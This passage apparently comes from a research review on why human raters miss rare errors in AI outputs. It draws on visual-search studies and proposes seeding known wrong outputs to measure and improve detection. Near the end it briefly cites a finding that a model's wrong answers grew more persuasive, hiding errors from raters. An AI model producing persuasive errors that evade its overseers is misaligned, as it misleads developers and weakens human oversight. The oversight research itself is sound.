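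Half of the raters at each prevalence would learn after every output whether they had been right, and half would get no feedback. Within each half, some would know the true error rate and others wouldn't, making twelve groups in all. It would also be useful to give some raters a false rate, for example by telling people in the 30% stream that only 2% of outputs are wrong. This would separate the effect of believing that errors are rare from the effect of seeing few of them. *Represented but misread* (2026) used a similar method on language models that had to tell AI-written texts from human ones, changing only a sentence that gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

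Raters should also mark the error they think they found. Otherwise, a rater who flags an incorrect output because of an accurate sentence in it gets credit for a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked this for AI overseers reviewing work with planted errors and found that 98.1% of their hits named the requirement the work had violated. The figure could be much lower for people reading long answers.

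The main results would be d′, c and reading time on the shared outputs. If rarity only makes raters demand more evidence before they mark an error, c should be higher in the 2% stream, while d′ and reading time stay about the same. For a rater with a d′ of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the ideal rise in c between 30% and 2% prevalence is about 1.5. If raters check less, reading time should fall, and d′ should probably fall with it. A lower c would mean that raters were broadening their idea of an error to include borderline outputs.

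The experiment would take 10,800 hours of rating, with 60 raters in each of the twelve groups and each rater working for 15 hours at three minutes per output. Even so, each group would provide only 360 judgments of the wrong outputs used for scoring. If those judgments were independent, comparing two groups would detect a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40% about four times in five. In practice the chance would be lower, because each rater contributes six judgments and many raters judge the same outputs.

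Researchers could begin with only the 30% and 2% streams, without giving raters feedback or telling them the error rate. This would take 1,800 hours and match the conditions many raters work under. If the miss rate were the same in both streams, that would be evidence against a large effect under those conditions, but raters who receive feedback or know the error rate might still show one.

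## Adding known targets to search and screening tasks

Search researchers have spent nearly twenty years trying to stop people from missing rare targets, though perhaps no one has tested how raters respond when errors become rarer. Most of the researchers' remedies failed. A more promising one is to mix in extra targets that someone already knows about. This raises experienced prevalence, the share of targets in everything a person sees, without changing the number of real targets.

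### Remedies that add no targets

Making people search for longer has done little to reduce the low-prevalence effect in difficult searches. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect. Nor did using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, because they still didn't search more thoroughly. Filming people helped them find more targets overall, but the low-prevalence effect was as large as before.

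Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects*, split a search for a T among Ls into two smaller searches. In one experiment, people saw the left or right half of the display before the other. In another, the two sets of letters were mixed together across the display. Neither arrangement eliminated the low-prevalence effect.

Studies disagree on whether adding a second reader reduces misses. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment by Wolfe's team in which two searchers missed as many targets as the better of the two did alone, because they tended to miss the same ones. In 2021, Melina Kunar and two colleagues found that a second reader reduced misses of rare targets. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite the experiment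 by Wolfe's team as a success, while Becker and colleagues cite it as a failure. The two papers may be using different standards, since a pair can miss fewer targets than a typical single reader and still miss more rare targets than common ones.

Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect in 2022 by asking people to pick the item that looked most like the target, rather than say whether a target was present. When there was a target, people often picked it. They couldn't answer "no target", so reluctance to report one couldn't cause a miss. But Becker and colleagues point out that people using this method pick an item in every display, so an airport officer would flag an item in every bag.

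Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) therefore added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was a target. The low-prevalence effect came back at that step, so at least some misses of rare targets seem to happen when people decide whether to report what they have found.

### False feedback and rewards

People miss fewer targets if they think they are missing a lot of them. In a letter search by Schwark and colleagues (2012), false feedback made people believe they had missed a target on 20% of the displays without one. They then missed fewer real targets but made more false alarms. At least a fifth of the displays seemed to them to contain a target, so the false feedback worked rather like adding targets. People also won and lost points for their answers, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of false feedback alone.

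Kunar and colleagues left out the points. They asked 60 people without medical training to search 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass pasted in. After each block, one group read a message saying that they were missing about 40% of cancers, while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but flagged more healthy mammograms, with no significant change in d′. In a second experiment, the message added that they were making too many false alarms. People who read it still made more false alarms than people without feedback, and the reduction in misses was not significant.

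Honest encouragement worked somewhat better. People who read an emotive passage about the importance of finding cancers missed fewer of them than people who read a neutral passage, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Signing a pledge to search carefully helped in a letter search but not with mammograms. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Larger rewards for rare targets have reduced misses in some experiments, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* notes contradictory findings by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist. At airports, most officers would never earn a reward for finding a bomb, and nobody could fine them for a bomb that went unnoticed. Adding known targets would solve both problems.

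### Threat image projection

Many countries require airports to add known targets to baggage screening through a system called threat image projection. The system occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, explosive or other threat into the X-ray of a passenger's bag as an officer examines it. If the officer reports the threat, they learn immediately that it was fake.

The system's main purpose is to train and monitor officers. Supervisors usually can't tell how many real threats an officer misses, but they can count the fictitious ones the officer misses. In the United States, officers whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

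Threat image projection also raises the prevalence that officers experience. If the system inserted a threat image into one bag in fifty, officers would see threats in at least 2% of bags, even if no passenger ever carried one. This higher prevalence might improve detection of real threats, in addition to any improvement from training.

The public evidence for this is thin. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues, who found that threat detection improved in airports with the system compared with airports without it. Officers also said the system made their work more engaging, so it may have kept them more alert. But airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, such as having newer equipment or better training. Real bombs are also too rare to give a useful detection rate, so the comparison probably relied on test items. Officers who regularly see projected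 threats could get better at recognising test images without getting equally better at finding real weapons.

This evidence is hard to improve on because US law treats performance data from the system as sensitive security information. Even the official records had gaps. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), charts the percentage of airports that did not report projection data between 2009 and 2014. GAO urged the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees US checkpoints, to make its testing data complete.

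### Bursts of common targets

Wolfe's team tested a different way of adding targets in their 2007 study of simulated luggage. According to Chen and Howe, people first practised on 300 bags, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags. Half the bags in each burst contained a weapon, and people got feedback after each bag. If the bursts were in addition to the 1,000 bags, about 16% of the bags people saw after practice contained a weapon.

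People no longer missed a larger share of weapons at 2% prevalence than at 50%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the bursts as the only one of seven manipulations in the study that improved detection of rare targets. But false alarms also rose, and d′ stayed about the same. People apparently kept using the lower criterion from the bursts when they searched the ordinary bags.

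Researchers later tried a burst with cytologists (2011). The cytologists became more willing to report a target both during the burst and afterwards, as had the newly trained airport officers, whose fourth set of bags was also a burst. Chen and Howe report that d′ also rose in both studies, unlike in the 2007 experiment, and suggest that the images explain the difference. Rarity had reduced d′ with the cell photographs and the officers' X-rays but not in the 2007 experiment, so the bursts in that experiment had no loss to reverse.

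For the officers, practice and the feedback they received during the burst could also explain the rise in d′.

How long the benefit lasts is also unclear. Chen and Howe cite evidence that the effects of a burst wear off within a few dozen trials. But in the 2007 experiment, the overall miss rate in ordinary bags stayed low even though the ten bursts, if evenly spaced, were about 100 ordinary bags apart.

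### Scattering known targets through a search

Becker and colleagues ran four experiments with undergraduates to test whether added targets would work as well if they appeared one at a time, as they do in threat image projection. They called the added displays probes.

In Experiment 1, people searched for a T among L-like letters in displays of 12 letters. Everyone completed an ordinary block of 250 displays, with a T in 10% of them and no feedback, and a block of the same kind with 50 extra displays. For 50 people, the extra displays were probes scattered at random, and all of them contained a T. For the other 52, they came in a single burst halfway through the block, and half of them contained a T. After each extra display that contained a T, a red circle marked the T for three seconds.

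The researchers analysed only the ordinary displays. People found more of the rare Ts in the block with extra displays, and the benefit didn't differ detectably whether the probes were scattered or came in a burst. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. People also took longer to answer "no target" (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76), so they may have searched more thoroughly.

Becker and colleagues interpret more hits without more false alarms as a gain in sensitivity rather than a criterion shift. They may be right, but false alarms were very rare, as in the first search experiments, so a criterion shift would be hard to detect. In Experiment 4, for example, probes raised the hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. If the false-alarm rate without probes was 1% and d′ didn't change, a criterion shift large enough to produce this gain would raise the false-alarm rate only to about 1.6%. Each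 person saw 120 ordinary displays without a target in each block, so the increase would be less than one false alarm per person per block. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or c in the usual way.

### Probes that don't resemble the target

Experiment 2 tested whether probes help people find targets that look different from the probes. People searched for two letters, T and O, among six L-like letters and six Qs. Each target appeared in 15 of the 150 ordinary displays, and the probe block added another 50 displays with a target. The researchers varied how many of these probes contained each letter, and analysed data from 160 people.

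The table shows how the results for a target vary with its share of the probes. Experienced prevalence is calculated from the numbers of displays. The gain is the average improvement in hit rate divided by the standard deviation of people's individual improvements.

| Share of probes with this target | Experienced prevalence of this target | Standardised gain in hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
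| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

The gain at 50% looks large partly because the researchers averaged over both letters, which reduces the noise in each person's score. In the unstandardised results, a target that appeared in every probe benefited significantly more than any other, and a target that appeared in none benefited significantly less.

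The probes did not help people find a target that never appeared in them, even though the share of displays with any target doubled from 20% to 40%. Because none of the 50 added displays contained that target, its experienced prevalence fell from 10% to 7.5%. People seem to respond to how often they see a particular target, as players of the smartphone baggage game did, rather than to how often they see any target.

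Other experiments suggest that added targets must resemble the real ones to help. Chen and Howe describe a test by Wolfe's team in which a water bottle appeared in 44% of displays but didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. They say a common tool did help people find a rarer one, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists common targets among the manipulations that failed.

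In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, people watched disks that repeatedly faded and returned, and reported any that stayed faint for too long. Some also had to report a red circle that occasionally flashed on the screen. This extra task narrowed the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones.

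This could be a serious limitation in airports, where threats vary widely in shape. Becker and colleagues doubt that an airport could show officers every relevant kind of threat often enough. But they chose the letters T and O because the two share almost no features, whereas many weapons do. People can also search for a category, so frequent images of guns and knives might help an officer find other weapons, though Becker and colleagues didn't test this.

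### Where people look after seeing probes

Experiment 3 used eye tracking to find out why probes help. It repeated the version in which one letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%, but with 32 people and 24 letters in each display. Probes raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%.

Most of the gain came from targets that people would otherwise never have looked at. Misses in which people never looked at the target fell from 17.8% of displays with a target to 12.5%. Misses in which they looked at the target but didn't report it fell from about 14.2% to 11.9%, not a significant change. But people didn't search more of the display. In displays without a target, they looked at about 16.5 letters in the ordinary block and 16.8 in the probe block, and took about as long to answer in both.

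The probes changed where people looked. People looked first at the Qs if most probes had contained an O, and at the L-like letters if most had contained a T. This bias lasted for about the first 12 places they looked. People seem to learn from the probes what to look for, so they reach a matching target before they give up. The bias is better evidence for a gain in sensitivity than the false-alarm rates are, because people who look in the right place have more information to judge from.

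The same experiment is weaker evidence that probes help only similar targets. Hit rates rose significantly for both letters, and the difference between the two gains could easily have been due to chance. Experiment 2 provides stronger evidence because it had many more people and a target that never appeared in the probes. People in Experiments 1, 2 and 4 also took longer to answer "no target" when there were probes, so a higher quitting threshold may contribute to the benefit, but Experiment 3 suggests that it isn't essential.

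### Whether probes need feedback

Probes could work by making targets seem more common, or by showing people what they have missed. Experiment 4 repeated the 80/20 version of the T and O search with 43 people who got feedback on the probes and 38 who did not. Without feedback, probes were indistinguishable from ordinary displays.

Probes improved detection of the more frequently probed letter about equally with feedback (standardised effect 0.55) and without it (0.54). Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by changing perceived prevalence. They still recommend feedback, because people who didn't get it missed about 30% of the probes, and probes they don't notice can't make targets seem more common.

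The direct evidence that feedback adds anything is weak. The feedback group found 75.1% of targets and the other group found 68.0%, but these averages include the ordinary block, in which nobody received feedback. The gap did not differ significantly between the two blocks, so it may partly reflect chance differences between the people in each group. Feedback also seemed to help with the less frequently probed letter, but the reported p-value of .042 comes from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about .08.

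Full feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, but feedback on probes also differs in what it covers. Every probe in Becker's experiments contained a target, so people could learn about their misses but not their false alarms. Drivers who were told only about missed hazards became more willing to report hazards than drivers who got feedback on every clip, and feedback on probes might have a similar advantage.

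### Replacing a second reader with known targets

Chen and Howe tested whether a breast-screening service should add known targets instead of having two people read every mammogram. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. If only one radiologist read each mammogram, the service could add a large number of images with known cancers, which Chen and Howe call catch trials, and keep the workload roughly the same.

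The researchers simulated both systems with students. In the first experiment, participants searched a noisy background for a faint T, which represented a malignant tumour. It appeared in 4% of displays, and an L representing a benign tumour appeared in another 4%. In the double-reading condition, seven pairs searched for the T, and a reviewer settled disagreements. In the catch-trial condition, 13 of the same 14 people searched alone, with enough added Ts to raise the prevalence they experienced to 44%. Participants knew why the Ts had been added and got feedback only on those displays. A reported T in an ordinary display counted only if at least one of two reviewers agreed.

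In the second experiment, the malignant tumours were fuzzy disks and the benign ones had sharp edges. These shapes looked more like real tumours and were easier to confuse with the background. Chen and Howe resampled their data many times to estimate the odds that each measure was higher or lower with catch trials. The table gives those odds as percentages.

| Catch trials compared with double reading | Letters | Fuzzy disks |
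|---|---|---|
| Higher hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| Higher false-alarm rate | 86% | More than 99.9% |
| Higher d′ | 76% | 46% |
| Lower c | 92% | 92% |

Catch trials probably lowered the criterion in both experiments, though the certainty of 92% is below what researchers usually require. It is doubtful that they raised d′ with letters, and there was no sign that they did with fuzzy disks. False alarms nearly tripled with the disks, to about 20%. Chen and Howe considered this too large an increase for a screening service and recommended against a clinical trial.

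### Why the two studies disagree

Becker's team compared the same people with and without probes, while Chen and Howe compared catch trials with a second reader. Catch trials could therefore have improved each person's search in Chen and Howe's study and still have done no better than a second reader.

The rules for combining answers probably put catch trials at a further disadvantage in this comparison. Suppose every searcher and reviewer detects 70% of targets, makes false alarms on 10% of other displays, and judges independently. Double reading then detects 78% of targets with 2.8% false alarms, for a d′ of 2.7. One searcher and two reviewers under the catch-trial rule detect 64% with 1.9% false alarms, for a d′ of 2.4. If catch trials had no effect, d′ should have been lower in the catch-trial condition than with double reading. It was about the same, which is weak evidence that catch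 trials helped, although people's real judgments were unlikely to be independent.

Chen and Howe's catch trials also raised experienced prevalence much further. People who respond to added targets as if they were real will lower their criterion, just as they would if misses had become more costly. If p is the real prevalence and q is the experienced prevalence, the formula for the best cut-off treats a miss as worse by a factor of:

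[q/(1 − q)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

Scattered probes in Becker's first experiment raised prevalence from 10% to 25%, which is equivalent to making a miss 3 times as bad. The factor is about 9 for the bursts in the 2007 luggage experiment and about 19 for Chen and Howe's catch trials. For an observer with a d′ of 2, the best cut-off falls by about 0.5 standard deviations in Becker's experiment and 1.5 in Chen and Howe's. Chen and Howe may have caused some of the extra false alarms by adding too many targets.

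The number of extra false alarms also depends on the difficulty of the search. Lowering the criterion adds many false alarms when harmless items often look like targets, but very few when they rarely do, as may have been the case for Becker's students. Chen and Howe's experiments fit this explanation, since false alarms rose much more clearly with the fuzzy disks than with the letters.

Probes may also help more when a display contains many separate objects. Becker's students could look at the Qs first if they expected an O. Chen and Howe's displays contained at most one faint shape on a noisy background, so there were no groups of objects to choose between. Their added and real targets looked identical, so a poor match between the two can't explain their result.

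Finally, Chen and Howe had only 13 or 14 searchers in each condition, compared with 102 in Becker's first experiment and 160 in the second. They could easily have missed a moderate gain in d′. Their recommendation against a clinical trial therefore seems too strong, especially since d′ rose in the studies of cytologists and airport officers. But in the 2007 experiment, which also used confusing images and didn't replace a second reader, bursts reduced misses without raising d′. In difficult searches, added targets seem more likely to increase people's willingness to report a target than their ability to tell targets from harmless items. Reporting more is still useful if a missed target is much worse than a false alarm.

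## Seeding known wrong outputs into a rater's queue

Developers could use the airports' method and put outputs they know to be wrong into a rater's queue. Companies that sell data labelling already mix in items with known answers, often called gold questions, to check their workers. A seeded error is a gold question that the rater should flag. Developers can use seeded errors to measure how many errors raters miss, to make errors seem more common, or to give raters a reason to check carefully. Each purpose needs a different setup.

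### Three purposes for a seeded error

Measurement is the simplest use of seeded errors, because the developer knows where they are and can count the ones raters approve. OpenAI measured human contractors this way in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using bugs inserted into code. Two AI critics caught many more of the bugs than the contractors, although the contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge they needed.

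Raising the share of wrong outputs that raters encounter takes many more seeded errors. Raters don't have to know about the seeds, and feedback isn't essential, as the letter searches by Becker and colleagues showed.

Seeding wrong outputs gives raters a reason to look for errors only if they know that seeds exist and that catching them has consequences, such as a bonus or further work.

| Purpose | Feedback on seeds | What raters need to know | Pay | Seeds needed |
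|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the miss rate | None until the measurement is over | Nothing | Independent of the seeds | Enough for a precise estimate |
| Raise experienced prevalence | Helpful, mainly after a missed seed | Nothing | Independent of the seeds | A large share of the queue |
| Give a reason to look | At the latest when the rater is paid | That seeds exist, how common they are and what catching one earns | Depends on the seeds | Few, if the bonus is large |

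One set of seeds can't easily serve all three purposes, because feedback and bonuses change how raters behave. A miss rate measured under those conditions doesn't apply to raters who receive neither.

Estimating the miss rate precisely also takes many seeds. If raters miss 30 of 100 seeds, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, even if every judgment is independent. At one seed per 100 outputs, a developer needs 10,000 ratings to reach that precision.

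### How many seeds it takes

Let p be the model's error rate and s the share of the queue that consists of seeds. Every seed is wrong, and so is a share p of the rest, which gives:

experienced prevalence = s + (1 − s)p

To reach a chosen experienced prevalence q, the developer needs:

s = (q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

The table applies this to a model that is wrong 2% of the time. It assumes a rater with a d′ of 2 who uses the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes at the prevalence they experience. The last two columns count only natural outputs (those that aren't seeds).

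| Experienced prevalence | Seeds as a share of the queue | Seeds per 1,000 natural outputs | Wrong approvals per 1,000 natural outputs | Correct outputs flagged per 1,000 natural outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0 | 17 | 2 |
| 10% | 8% | 89 | 11 | 18 |
| 50% | 49% | 960 | 3 | 156 |

Adding 89 seeds per 1,000 natural outputs raises the share of wrong outputs in the queue from 2% to 10%. Among the natural outputs, this prevents about 6 wrong approvals and adds about 16 false alarms. Total mistakes go up, so seeding is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is at least three times as bad as a false alarm, even before counting the time raters spend on the seeds. At three minutes each, the seeds take nearly four and a half hours, or about 46 minutes for each wrong approval prevented.

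That may still be a good use of the time. If the developer instead had someone recheck 89 randomly chosen approved outputs, those outputs would contain only one or two errors.

Going further, to 50%, is much harder to justify. Raters would spend almost half their time on seeds, and preventing each additional wrong approval would take nearly six hours of rating and add 18 false alarms.

The benefit would also be smaller if raters adjusted their cut-off by less than the formula gives, as drivers did in the road-hazard experiment. A rater who moved only halfway to the best cut-off for 10% prevalence would approve about 3 fewer wrong outputs per 1,000 and flag 4 more correct ones.

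In principle, a developer could get the same change just by asking raters to flag anything doubtful. It makes sense to try this first, though warnings about rare hazards didn't noticeably help drivers.

Even a few seeds planted only for measurement will change the rater's behaviour slightly. If seeds make up 1% of the queue, experienced prevalence rises from 2% to 3%, and the miss rate of the rater in the table falls from 83% to 77%. If the developer then removed the seeds, the measured miss rate would no longer apply.

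### A field experiment on a medical labelling platform

The most relevant experiment is Study 2 of Epping and colleagues, in which 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed blast cells. They used DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the six researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

A third of the images had known answers, and participants got feedback on those as soon as they responded. They got no feedback on the other two thirds, which were the images to be labelled. Blasts made up 20% of the images to be labelled in every group, but among the known images they made up 20% for some groups and 50% for others. Half of the groups answered yes or no, while the others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. This made four groups of 67 to 75 people, and the researchers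 randomly assigned the app's users to them.

Participants had no time limit, and the researchers analysed only the results of those who judged at least 200 images. The best twelve in each contest won between $1 and $30.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the images to be labelled and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50% of the feedback, individuals missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. This happened with both ways of answering.

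Balancing the two error rates can increase the total number of errors. The figures for the 20% groups imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. If balanced feedback made both error rates equal without changing d′, each would be about 23%. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, people would miss about 29 fewer blasts but raise about 85 more false alarms.

The contest rules may have reduced misses more than the higher prevalence did. The prevalence participants experienced rose only from 20% to 30%, because two thirds of the images were the same in every group. But only known images counted towards the prizes, and participants couldn't tell which images were known until they had answered. Participants in the balanced groups therefore had the best chance of winning if they judged every image as though half of them showed blasts. Seeds that neither bring feedback nor affect pay might reduce misses much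 less.

### Combining and correcting the answers

When the researchers also combined the answers of nine randomly chosen people for each image, balanced feedback again reduced misses and increased false alarms. The most striking result came from groups whose feedback contained only 20% blasts, after the researchers used the known images to correct people's answers.

People who give probabilities can be consistently too low or too high. Epping and colleagues corrected this with a formula that turns a stated probability x into a new one, f:

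ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(x/(1 − x)) + β

Changing β moves every answer up or down, and changing α makes answers more or less extreme. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the correct answers for the known images, then used them to adjust the answers for the images to be labelled. They did this first for each person and then again for the averages of nine people. The table gives approximate results for the groups whose feedback contained 20% blasts, counting any probability above 50% as a "blast" answer.

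| Source of the label | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no answers | 28% | Below 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | 55% | Below 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and then as a group | 9% | 3% |

Correcting each person's answers increased the number of missed blasts. Epping and colleagues say that individual correction can overshoot when targets are rare, but it may have worked as intended, since an accurate probability for a rare target seldom exceeds 50% unless the evidence is strong. For someone with a d′ of 1.5 at 20% prevalence, the cut-off with the fewest mistakes gives a miss rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, close to the corrected figures.

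The second correction helped because the average of nine cautious answers is too cautious. In one example dataset, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. If nine people each give a probability of 35% when only 20% of cells are blasts, all nine have seen something suspicious, and together they have better evidence than any one of them. With α = 1 and β = 1.7, the formula turns 35% into 75%, so a blast that the plain average would have missed is detected.

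After the second correction, the miss rate fell steadily as the researchers combined more people's judgments, whereas without it the rate stayed near 55%. Even without any correction, averaging people's probability estimates led to far fewer missed blasts than combining their yes/no votes.

This gives developers a good reason to ask raters how likely an output is to be wrong. The known items can then improve the labels without making errors seem more common. But the known items used for the correction have to resemble the real ones, as they did here because the researchers had split a single collection of images at random.

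The researchers then trained image-recognition models on the different sets of labels and tested them on new cells. The models mostly reproduced the raters' pattern of errors. They missed more blasts when the feedback had contained 20% blasts than when it had 50%, and among the 20% groups, the labels corrected twice gave the lowest miss rate.

However, the models didn't copy every mistake. Those trained on yes/no labels from the 20% groups missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% in the labels. For every set of labels, the models' probabilities were less accurate than those in the labels they were trained on.

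### From cell images to text

A rater reading an AI's answer has a more varied task than the participants in the blood-cell experiment, who looked for one kind of target in each image and didn't have to search a long document, look anything up or follow an argument. Blasts were also ten times as common as errors from a model that is wrong 2% of the time. The experiment shows that known items can shift people's judgments in paid labelling work, but the effect on text could be much larger or smaller.

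*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues) is an older study of a task closer to reading, in which people judged how relevant search results were. They trained on questions with known answers and then saw more of them during the work. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021), individual raters and majority votes both did best when each possible answer was equally common among the known questions, similar to the balanced feedback on DiagnosUs. But raters saw one known question for every four questions, and the system warned and then blocked those who did badly, so this was a much heavier intervention than an occasional seed.

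Hettiachchi and colleagues ran their own experiment on a task that, like proofreading, requires finding every instance of something. Workers had to draw a box around every face in a photograph, and they did worse when a photograph contained more faces, up to 14. Known items with feedback improved quality, and they worked better still when workers met them both before and during the task and when the results led to warnings or bonuses. The best version improved the accuracy of the boxes by about 7% over the baseline. Paying for each face, paying bonuses afterwards, splitting up the task and having workers improve on each other's boxes did not improve quality. Faces were common in these photographs, however, so the experiment doesn't test whether known items help people find something rare.

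### Paying raters to catch seeded errors

As errors become rarer, paying raters for correct final outputs becomes an expensive way to make them check. To avoid this, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make each task a "sentinel" with probability ρ (rho). In a sentinel task, the AI's output is deliberately wrong, and the rater earns a bonus b for submitting the correct answer instead. Raters know ρ and b but can't tell which tasks are sentinels.

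Let e be the worker's effort, q(e) the chance of correcting a wrong output at that effort, and c(e) the cost of the effort to the worker. If μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the worker, the expected gain from the sentinel bonus is:

ρ × q(e) × μ(b) − c(e)

The worker should keep trying harder until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to the expected bonus. In symbols, where q′ and c′ are the rates at which q and c increase with effort:

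ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

The model's natural error rate doesn't appear in this condition, so the incentive stays the same as the model improves. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a check costs the worker $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, checking is worthwhile when b × 0.8 × 5% is at least $1, so the bonus b must be at least $25. At that bonus, the employer pays an average of about $1 per output. With 1% sentinels, the bonus must be $125, but the average is still about $1. Paying for every correct output would instead cost nearly $125 per output at a 1% error rate.

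Sentinels may still have to be fairly common. Yin and colleagues work out the best share for an employer who wants to estimate an average from the labels on a fixed budget. In their simplest case, a worker corrects a share e of the AI's errors at a cost of e²/2. If the cost of making sentinels is negligible and w is the fixed payment per task, the best share for a worker who values every dollar equally is:

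ρ = [√(w² + wb²) − w] ÷ b²

With a fixed payment of $1 per task, the best share of sentinels is 31% for a $2 bonus and 9% for a $10 bonus. These figures don't apply directly to a developer trying to catch errors, but they show that a modest bonus can require many sentinels.

The scheme is theoretical, and no one has tested it with real workers. In simulations, it reached the same precision as other methods for about 80% less money with survey data and about 70% less with protein data. But the simulated workers followed the effort formula exactly, and real workers may ignore a small chance of a bonus. The theory also assumes that the employer knows how effort affects accuracy.

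In the model, workers must supply the right answer to earn the bonus, but a rater who only approves or flags outputs could earn every bonus by flagging everything. To prevent this, the developer could ask raters to identify the error, or seed outputs known to be correct and deduct money for flagging them. If wrong and correct seeds are equally common and the bonus equals the deduction, raters earn the most by using the cut-off for 50% prevalence, however good the AI model becomes. That could produce far more false alarms than the developer wants, so the deduction might have to be larger than the bonus.

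A pass mark is a simpler incentive, but it encourages raters to do just enough to pass. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a bonus for passing a test made of known questions. If raters didn't change their behaviour, a longer test would very quickly separate careful raters from careless ones. But raters who know the test is accurate can reduce their effort until they're just above the pass mark, where luck still affects the result. In the theory, the variance of the pass-or-fail result therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of known questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a little more than half.

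### Estimating the errors that got through

Seeds can also indicate how many natural errors remain undetected. Software testers have a method for this called error seeding. They plant bugs in a program, see how many of them the testers find, and assume that testers find natural bugs at the same rate. For a rater's queue, the estimate is:

natural errors ≈ natural errors found × seeds planted ÷ seeds found

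Suppose 1,000 natural outputs contain 20 errors and the developer adds 50 seeds. Raters find 35 seeds and 14 natural errors. Since they found 70% of the seeds, the estimated total of natural errors is 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20, which means they missed about 6. Someone has to confirm first that the 14 are real errors, because counting false alarms would make the estimate too high.

The method underestimates the number of errors if seeds are easier to spot than natural errors. Suppose raters catch 45 of the 50 seeds but only 9 of the 20 natural errors. The estimated total is 9 × 50 ÷ 45 = 10, so the developer believes one error remains when there are 11. In general, the estimate equals the true number of errors multiplied by the catch rate for natural errors and divided by the catch rate for seeds.

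It would also hide the problem Wen and colleagues found, in which wrong answers became more persuasive. If the model's errors became harder to see and raters caught only 5 of the 20, the estimate would fall from 10 to about 6, and the developer would probably conclude that the model had improved.

### Making seeds that resemble real errors

Planted errors seem to be easier to find than real ones, at least for AI reviewers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers and tested AI review systems on them. All the systems did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones. Human raters who checked 50 contradictions gave lower marks for how well the text flowed around them, which may be one reason they stood out.

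*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a similar problem with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first versions were so basic that AI models found them immediately. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete information as well as insert mistakes, such as by removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Human raters may respond differently from AI reviewers, but a strong model's real errors are unlikely to look like crude insertions to either group.

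The model's own past errors would make more realistic seeds, but if 2% of outputs are wrong, experts have to check about 4,450 to collect the 89 seeds in the earlier example. A developer can reduce the checking needed per rater by showing the same seeds to many raters. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) says that preparing enough varied and representative known items for training workers also takes a lot of lead time.

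Past errors are also a biased sample, because a developer can reuse only the ones somebody caught. If experts overlook the most persuasive errors, seeds made from their findings will be too easy to spot. Testing the model on problems whose answers a program can check would avoid this, but only for subjects such as mathematics and programming.

Seeds with indisputable answers can also be too easy. Liu and colleagues recommend known questions that have certain answers and look like the rest of the work. To find them, they picked the pairs of answers on which a reward model was most confident. For most of the datasets they tried, the model's preferences matched human judgments on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. Seeding these pairs is a sensible way to identify raters who aren't trying, but it poorly measures how often careful raters miss subtle errors.

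One experiment with 90 raters used realistic questions with known answers to identify careless raters. Raters who got all of these questions right were more accurate on the other questions than raters who got at least one wrong. The gap was larger than with questions that told raters which option to choose. This shows that realistic questions are better at identifying careless raters, but not that they make anyone more careful.

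Varying the seeded errors matters if the aim is to improve detection, because known targets in visual search mainly helped people find targets that looked similar. Raters whose queue is seeded only with wrong dates might learn to check dates but get no better at noticing a missing warning.

### When raters recognise the seeds

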